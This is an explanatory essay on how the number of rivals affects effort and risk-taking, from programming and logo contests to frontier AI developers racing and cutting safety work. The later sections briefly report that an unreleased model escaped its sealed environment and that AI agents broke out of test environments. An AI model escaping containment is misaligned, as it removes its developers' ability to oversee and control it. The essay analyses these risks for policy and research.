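Extra rivals may also discourage effort, as in the contests with costly effort described earlier, and lower everyone's results. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combines this effect with the benefit of more draws in a single model. Which effect is larger depends on how unpredictable the results are. In the table, going from 15 to 20 entrants discourages everyone enough to lower the average score from 50 to 48.5.

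| Standard deviation of scores | Best of 15 | Best of 20 if effort stays the same | Best of 20 if effort falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (routine task) | 58.7 | 59.3 | 57.8 |
| 20 (uncertain task) | 84.7 | 87.3 | 85.8 |

Five more entrants make the best result slightly worse on the routine task and slightly better on the uncertain one.

### Programmers in rooms of 15 to 20

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, found this pattern in data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular competitions, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Automated tests checked each solution, and a correct one earned more points the sooner it was submitted. TopCoder divided the hundreds of entrants into virtual "rooms" of at most 20, and people competed mainly against others in their room, whose names they could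 see in a list with colours showing skill ratings.

Every room in a division received the same problems, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same task. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests (one room working on one problem) from 2001 to 2007. Room sizes differed mostly by accident, because entrants didn't arrive in multiples of 20 and some people who registered didn't show up. The comparisons also adjust for the skill ratings of each room's entrants.

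The researchers measured a problem's uncertainty by counting the fields of knowledge it drew on. TopCoder's designers classified problems into 16 categories, such as geometry, sorting and graph theory. About half of the problems belonged to only one category and had a standard solution method. One of these asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about a basketball game combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 66 submitted a solution and 47 of those passed.

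The number of fields a problem combines is an indirect measure of uncertainty, and it may also reflect difficulty. But scores did vary more on problems that combined fields. The top-rated programmer in a room also seemed less likely to win on those problems, although that difference was not statistically significant.

| Effect of one more rival, in points | All problems | One field | Several fields |
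|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room, which was 283 points, by about 1.6 percent. When Boudreau and colleagues pooled all problems, extra rivals barely changed the best score. But going from 15 rivals to 20 would lower the best score by about 27 points on problems from one field and raise it by about 11 points on problems from several fields.

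The difference between routine and uncertain problems is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a rise on uncertain problems is weaker. The estimate is 2.2 points, but the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 1.9 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. It is safer to conclude that extra rivals clearly hurt the best result on routine problems and did not hurt it on uncertain ones.

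Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study can't show what happens when a second or third competitor joins. The fall in average scores was about the same when the researchers added other TopCoder contests with a wider range of sizes, and in contests without cash prizes, where programmers competed for rank and reputation. But the tasks were short and people could vary only how hard they concentrated, so a company deciding how much money to invest might respond differently.

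### No sign of bolder programmers

Boudreau and colleagues examined the whole range of scores but did not observe how much risk each programmer took. An extra rival lowered the score at the 25th percentile by 1.7 points and at the 90th by 9.4. High scores therefore moved closer to low ones, whereas riskier strategies would be expected to spread them out. Part of this narrowing may come from the scoring system, since scores can't fall below zero.

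The results are consistent with extra programmers giving a contest more chances at a high score while each programmer tried a little less hard. Programmers in these contests had to find a correct solution quickly, which may have left little room for risky approaches that could earn an exceptional score.

A sponsor might also use rooms to get many entries while discouraging entrants less. Hundreds of programmers attempted each problem, but each programmer had at most 19 direct rivals. A sponsor who divided entrants this way for a real design problem could keep the best entry from all the rooms, but would have to offer a prize or some other reward for winning each room.

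### Measuring originality in logos

*Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018), a working paper published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2020, examines whether rivals make people bolder by tracking what each contestant tried in 122 logo contests on an online platform. In each contest, a sponsor described its business and offered a single prize. On average, 33 designers took part, and many submitted several designs. While the contest was open, the sponsor could rate designs from one to five stars. Designers saw their own ratings and how many rival designs had each rating, but not which rival designs these were.

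Fewer than 4 percent of rated designs received five stars, but these made up more than 40 percent of winners. By Gross's estimates, one five-star design raised a designer's chance of winning as much as 12 four-star designs or nearly 2,000 one-star designs. A competitor's new five-star design therefore hurt a designer's chance of winning far more than a new low-rated design did.

Gross counted a design as original if it looked unlike the same designer's earlier entries in that contest. To measure this, Gross used software similar to the kind that finds matching pictures on the web, which compares the basic shapes and outlines of two images and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Two logos by one designer that shared a circular frame but otherwise looked quite different scored 0.31, while two that differed mainly in their lettering scored 0.71. A second method of comparing images gave similar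 results.

Strong rivals don't appear at random, because an attractive contest may draw both better rivals and more ambitious work. Gross therefore relied on the fact that sponsors rated designs at unpredictable moments, so some designers knew about a five-star rival and others didn't yet. Designers did not respond to ratings that the sponsor had not yet given, which supports the view that they were reacting to learning about a rival's rating.

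### The first strong rival and the third

Designers without a five-star rival became cautious after their first five-star rating, and their next entry was typically a near copy of the successful one. Competing against a five-star design reversed about half of this rise in similarity. Gross found no comparable effect on designers with low ratings, who had little reason to reuse their earlier work.

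He then estimated what a designer with a five-star design would do near the end of a contest. She could submit a variation on her earlier work and continue, submit an original design and continue, or submit a last design and stop. The chance of a variation was highest, at 46 percent, when there were no five-star rival designs. The chance of an original design peaked at 52 percent when there was one, and was lower when there were two or more. With three or more, the chance that she would stop approached 70 percent.

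Among designers who kept submitting, work was no more original with two or three strong rivals than with one. The additional rivals mainly caused designers to stop submitting.

Gross explains the pattern with a model in which a designer's chance of winning is the total quality of her designs divided by the total quality of everyone's. In an example with invented numbers, her first design has a quality of 1, and a variation on it adds another 1. An original design adds 4 with a probability of 40 percent and 0.25 otherwise. Making either one takes work that she considers equivalent to giving up a tenth of the prize.

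| Total quality of rivals' designs | Chance of winning if she stops | With a variation | With an original design | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 79% | variation |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 52% | original design |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 37% | original design |
| 20 | 5% | 9% | 12% | stop |

When a designer is well ahead, a brilliant second design adds little to her chance of winning, so a reliable one is better. Against stronger rivals, she gains more from a brilliant design. When rivals are very strong, even the original design raises her chance of winning by only seven percentage points, which is not worth the work.

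The chance that at least one designer produces original work can be calculated from the estimates of each designer's choices, assuming that each five-star design belongs to a different person and that they choose independently. With two such designers, the chance that at least one continues with an original design is 1 − 0.48², or 77 percent. With four, it is 76 percent if each stops 70 percent of the time and those who continue all submit original designs, and lower if some submit variations instead. The sponsor may therefore gain little originality from the third and fourth strong designers.

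These results are about strong rival designs, not the number of entrants, and one person could have produced several of the five-star designs. Still, this measure is much closer to a count of serious rivals than those in the sports studies, and this is the only study here that identifies bolder attempts as well as more of them.

### Are original designs really gambles?

The sponsors' ratings can't show whether original work is riskier than a variation, because a designer who already has five stars can't get a higher rating. Gross hired five professional designers to rate all 316 five-star designs on a scale from 1 to 10, and excluded one who gave very low ratings. The other four rated original designs about half a standard deviation higher than variations, and disagreed more about the original designs.

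Gross concludes that original work is riskier but better on average. The evidence that it is riskier is indirect, because disagreement about one design isn't the same as variation in quality between designs. The panel also saw only designs that had already earned five stars, so it missed the original ideas that failed, which probably makes originality look more rewarding than it was. If original work is better on average, it isn't a pure mean-preserving spread, and a designer might choose it even without a contest. Designers' choices changed when strong rivals appeared, which is better evidence that competition itself affected them.

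### When entrants use AI tools

AI tools make it easier to produce extra entries, and platforms have adopted different rules about them. 99designs' *Generative AI in Design Contests* bars such tools from logo contests and lets clients decide whether to allow them in most other categories. 48hourslogo's *Control AI-Generated Logo Submissions* gives sponsors the same choice and advertises AI as a source of more options. None of the studies below varies the number of entrants in contests where everybody uses AI, but several help distinguish making more attempts from making riskier ones.

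Zhou, Lee and Gu compared artists on an online platform who used AI with similar artists who didn't. Some of the AI users contributed more novel works in total because they produced so much more, but a smaller share of their works was novel. AI seems to have led these artists to make more attempts, but not bolder ones. However, they were not competing for a prize.

Extra entries are also worth less if they resemble one another. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared ideas from GPT-4 with entries to a contest for business ideas that reduce waste, which attracted 125 people. Evaluators gave the human entries an average novelty score of 3.51, compared with 3.47 for ideas that GPT-4 produced in one session and 3.23 for ideas from separate sessions. A sponsor who wants unusual ideas may therefore get less from a hundred entries by one model than from a hundred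 people. The models available in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so the gap may have changed.

Competition could push AI users towards more variety. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) used a theoretical model to show that producers who compete for customers have a reason to avoid making what everyone else's model makes. In *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran a randomised trial with a creative writing task and found that incentives affect how similar AI makes people's work.

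AI can also be a new rival in a contest. *Threatened by AI* compared designers' behaviour before and after a platform introduced an AI system for simple logos. Some designers who had worked mostly on simple logos left, while more capable ones moved to complex contests. Successful designers submitted more entries per contest, with more complexity and emotional content. Unsuccessful designers entered more contests without changing the quality of their work. The departures and the extra effort resemble what Gross found, but other things on the platform may also have changed between the two periods.

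AI may also weaken the link between good results and original work. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who divide their effort between creative work, which depends on their own expertise, and routine work, which AI makes more productive. In the model, contestants shift effort from creative to routine work as AI improves, and a steeper set of prizes partly reverses the shift. Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used more creative techniques than weaker ones but about the same number of routine ones. All of these competitions took place before the release of ChatGPT, when AI tools were weak, so the predicted loss of creative effort remains untested.

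## Would more AI developers make an extreme gamble more likely?

A company that builds advanced AI can gamble by training its next model with an untried method. If the method fails, its investors lose money and a rival moves ahead. The company can also gamble by cutting safety work short to release the model sooner. If the model then escapes the company's control or helps someone build a weapon, people with no stake in the company suffer too.

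More developers bring more technical bets, which can benefit everyone else, and more cuts to safety work, which can harm them. Ten independent technical bets, each with a 20 percent chance of success, have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success. Ten independent cuts to safety work, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, have a 40 percent chance of causing at least one.

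The two kinds can overlap, because training a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sealed environment.

### More developers, more chances

Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of taking an extreme gamble with safety, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one gambles is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14 percent with three developers and 40 percent with ten. If all developers always make the same choice, the chance stays at 5 percent however many there are. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a mistaken belief that some safety test is unnecessary, the chance is about 10 percent with three developers and 25 percent with ten.

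Real developers probably fall in between, since they hire from one another and read the same research. To keep the chance at 14 percent with ten independent developers, each would have to cut its probability from 5 percent to about 1.5 percent.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the comparison with dice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models. That is a fair objection to assuming a fixed 5 percent risk, but it makes it more important to know whether extra rivals change how careful developers are.

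An extreme gamble could become more likely as the number of developers grows, even if none of them cares about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good and can each act without the others' consent. If each follows her own judgment, somebody acts more often than is best, because a single person who overrates the action can take it. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

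Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, with a value of −1 where 0 is neutral. Each developer independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above 0. The chance that at least one developer releases the model is 16 percent with one developer, 40 percent with three, and 82 percent with ten.

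*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse does not affect every group. Developers who know that they may be the most optimistic can allow for it. If each of the ten releases the model only when its estimate is above about 1.1, the chance of a wrong release falls back to 16 percent. Even with this caution, at least one of the ten would almost always release the model if its true value were +1.

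The remedy requires each developer to know how many others face the same choice and to put the common good first. A company in a race may lose the prize by holding back, so it has a reason to ignore the remedy. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that individuals defer more to the group but, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out, they concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support this.

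*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI far more capable than people, where the least cautious developer may decide the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of the programmes. Most of the 72 were probably nowhere near building anything dangerous, so the number relevant to this risk is much smaller.

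### A disaster that every developer shares

In the earlier contest between safe and novel designs, a gamble that won one time in five became worthwhile once there were six contestants. Now suppose each gamble also causes a disaster with probability r, and a disaster makes every developer lose D, where the prize is worth 1.

If everyone plays safe, each developer expects 1/n of the prize. One that gambles alone expects q − rD, where q is the chance that the gamble wins. Leaving an all-safe field therefore pays only if

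n > 1/(q − rD).

With q = 0.2 and rD = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 6.7, so it takes seven developers instead of six to make the gamble worthwhile. If rD is 0.2 or more, a developer's expected loss from the gamble is at least as large as its expected gain, so no developer will switch to it when all the others play safe, however many there are.

A shared disaster makes developers more careful, but with seven or more of them, each still gambles some of the time. The equilibrium is then the same as for a gamble that costs 0.05 to build, because the risk of disaster and the building cost each reduce the gambler's own payoff by 0.05 on average. However, a disaster also harms the other developers, which a building cost does not.

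| Developers | Chance that each one gambles | Average number of gambles | Each one's expected prize | Each one's expected loss from disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 7 | 11% | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 61% | 6.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 84% | 16.9 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

With ten developers, each loses three times as much as it wins, and all would do better to play safe and take 0.10 each. But a developer that stops gambling reduces its own loss by only 0.05, gives up the same amount in expected prize, and is still exposed to the others' gambles. If it also had to compensate its nine rivals for the losses its gambles caused them, it would count a loss of 0.5 per gamble and would never take one.

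The table adds up the damage from every disaster. If a disaster can happen only once, for example because it destroys the whole industry, each gamble adds less danger when others are already gambling. With a 5 percent chance per gamble, nine gamblers create a 37 percent chance of disaster, and a tenth raises it only to 40 percent. *The Suicide Region* (2025) goes further with a two-player model in which a catastrophe that both would suffer, whoever caused it, has no effect on their decision to race. They stop racing only if each has to bear the losses from the ruin it causes.

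Much depends on how large the person deciding thinks D is. A company can't lose more than it has. If bankruptcy would cost it a tenth of the prize, a 5 percent chance of disaster gives an rD of 0.005, and six developers are enough again. A founder who counts her own life and everyone else's might put D at ten times the prize. A 2 percent chance of disaster would then stop her from gambling, however many developers there were.

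Developers are also likely to disagree about the danger. Suppose each developer's estimate of rD is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A developer with the average estimate, 0.2, would never gamble while all the others play safe, but one with an estimate below 0.2 − 1/n would. The chance that at least one developer's estimate is that low is zero in a field of five, 41 percent in a field of six and 94 percent in a field of ten.

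### What *Racing to the Precipice* proves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how the number of AI developers affects the risk of disaster. Each of n teams chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

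Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. When μ is 5, dropping them gains only a fifth as much as moving across the whole range.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team suffers from its lower safety only if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

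s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that number is above 1. Every additional team makes it less likely that a given team will be the one whose AI fails, so each takes less care.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which all capabilities are public. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when e is 0.5.

| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows | μ = 1, own capability known | μ = 1, all public | μ = 5, own capability known | μ = 5, all public |
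|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 17% | 38% |

When μ is 5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams keep full safety and the risk is zero in every row. Adding teams never reduces the risk in that case or when capabilities are public.

The exception is the column where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weaker teams then cut their safety, and a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins. Armstrong and colleagues compared two teams with five and found that five could be safer. Their formula also implies that the risk is lowest with four teams and higher with more, because the capability below which a team cuts its safety, en − e + 1, rises with every entrant. With ten teams it is above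 5, so even the strongest teams cut their safety.

Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, so adding teams raises the risk only by changing incentives. The increase would be larger if several developers' systems were dangerous at once. Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. With five teams, μ = 1 and no information, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 60 percent to 20 percent, below the risk with three teams at the original enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study firms that share the prize.

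### Newer models with more developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of a catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win, as in the field of ten above.

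Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that spends more finishes sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

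Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay as soon as the reduction reached r. With three labs the two thresholds are 8.3 and 0.25 percent a month.

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability | Months of development | Chance of catastrophe |
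|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 3 under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so the table illustrates a mechanism and doesn't estimate the danger. The number of labs matters less above four because the labs have no computing power left to move.

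These figures assume that five labs working at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two. Gan also considers the opposite assumption, that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The threshold then goes from 7.5 percent with two labs to 8.3 with three and back to 7.5 with five, because a month's head start improves a lab's odds by less when it has many rivals. By that formula, each of five labs would work at the same speed as each of two, but together the five would create two and a half times the danger.

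The two papers differ on whether one careful developer can slow the others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down in response to a believable commitment to caution. In Gan's model, they follow a small slowdown only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times as much as a lab that doesn't win it, where N is the number of labs. Two labs always meet this condition, but the prize must be worth more than three times as much as a losing lab when there are three labs, and more than 15 times as much when there are five. With three labs, if one slows to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, while all three together could cut it to 6 percent.

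In the simulated races between language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily as groups grew from three players to five. The pattern depended on the model, and some models that could state the rules lost track of the state of the race. In that game, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, failure hurts only the company that took the risk, so neither study tests how people or models treat a danger to everyone.

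### When the newcomer is more careful

In all these models, the added developers are much like the existing ones. Amodei defends the founding of Anthropic by arguing that an extra developer can lower the total risk if it is more careful than the rest. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, he writes, those companies take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

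His evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and nobody can observe how the industry would behave without Anthropic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar effect in theory. In some conditions, a cautious public project can improve outcomes because it gives private competitors a reason to be more careful, according to UChicago News. A developer competing for a commercial prize would find it harder to stay cautious.

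### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI voluntarily paused work twice in 2026, which a developer that cared only about winning would not do. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model might cross the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

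OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

Anthropic also slowed down. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help improve the next one. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors therefore didn't seem to expect the delay to ruin its position, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

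These events may show that companies can hold back even when they have strong rivals. In the shared-disaster example, this would mean that some developers estimate rD to be high enough to outweigh the prize. Outside pressure may also have helped. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links the change in OpenAI's attitude to warnings from former researchers, resignations and disclosures about AI agents that had broken out of their test environments.

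Rivalry may instead have limited how far the companies were willing to go. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. One would expect that gap if Anthropic wants to be more cautious than competition allows it to be by itself. But Amodei describes the voluntary measures as first steps, so Anthropic may lengthen its wait later.

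Several proposals try to solve this by binding every company at once. Amodei wants legislation on risk assessments, audits, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). His limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text before its later stages of training.

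Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied that each lab measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. A rule that limits one kind of gamble can also lead developers to another. Kaplan warned that a cap on the first stage of training would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models with nearly the same perplexity, GPT-4o and o1, scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

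The companies' only joint agreement so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't limit speed. The six AI and chip companies that signed it on 29 September 2026 committed to safety controls and audits, with no penalties. In Gan's model, the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every lab used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the three-lab case would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would also race faster.

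Calls for a slowdown don't reveal much about motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first made his call, and was preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. In Cabral's races between two firms, the leader often prefers the gap to stay the same, so a self-interested leader might ask for the same rules as a sincere one. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would make their support more credible, since it also serves their interests.

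Too much else changed in 2026 to isolate the effect of the number of developers. But companies sometimes chose to delay while competing that year, which the simplest winner-take-all model would not predict.

### Does the first developer take everything?

The case for gambling is strongest when only the first developer earns anything. Under the one-half rule for symmetric gambles, gambling is worthwhile with three or more evenly matched companies if the market has room for one large developer, but only with seven or more if it has room for three of equal size.

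The current prize looks divisible, because customers can switch between AI services and a handful of companies compete for market share. The prize companies expect could be different. If the first to build AI that greatly speeds up its own improvement could pull permanently ahead, as some developers fear or hope, second place might be worth little.

In Gan's model, the value of a head start affects the chance of catastrophe about as much as the number of labs does. In the main case, which has three labs, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, so the contest is well short of winner-take-all. The chance of catastrophe in this case is 75 percent. Halving the value of a head start cuts it to 49 percent, and removing one lab cuts it to 53 percent. Doubling the value of a head start raises it to 81 percent, as does adding a lab.

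Copying makes a head start less valuable. A laggard that can reproduce the leader's advance in a few weeks has less reason to take an extreme gamble, and the leader gains less by taking one. Gan found that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, so they retain part of the advantage. Published findings also reach foreign rivals.

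Publication could also increase the number of developers. If copying is cheap, companies that could never have done the original research can build dangerous systems, and the outcome may depend on the least careful of them. So copying weakens the incentive to gamble but adds developers who might gamble anyway. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much computing power a copier still needs.

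### The dangers of having fewer

Having fewer developers would mean fewer chances for a bad gamble, but it would also give more power to those that remain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power", though OpenAI, as a competitor, has an interest in that conclusion. But Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), also counts AI companies among the main risks, because they control large data centres and the most capable models, and some can influence many millions of users.

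Fewer companies may also try fewer approaches. Letina's result about research projects suggests that a merger can end work that only one firm would have paid for, possibly including safety work. If the two or three remaining companies all relied on the same safety method, a flaw in it would affect every advanced system.

The effect of having fewer developers also depends on how the number is reduced. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but lowers the risk of catastrophe in some markets and raises it in others. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) instead proposes that companies stay separate but work together on safety research. Agreements between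 rivals can conflict with competition law, though Gan argues that standards for pace and safety differ from agreements about prices.

A merger inside one country wouldn't remove foreign rivals. RAND, a research organisation, modelled an international race to AGI and concluded that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. If so, even an industry with only one company on each side might still gamble, as in Gan's two-lab race, which has a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes RAND's conclusion, arguing that governments overestimate what they would gain by winning and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If that is right, two countries could both gain by slowing down.
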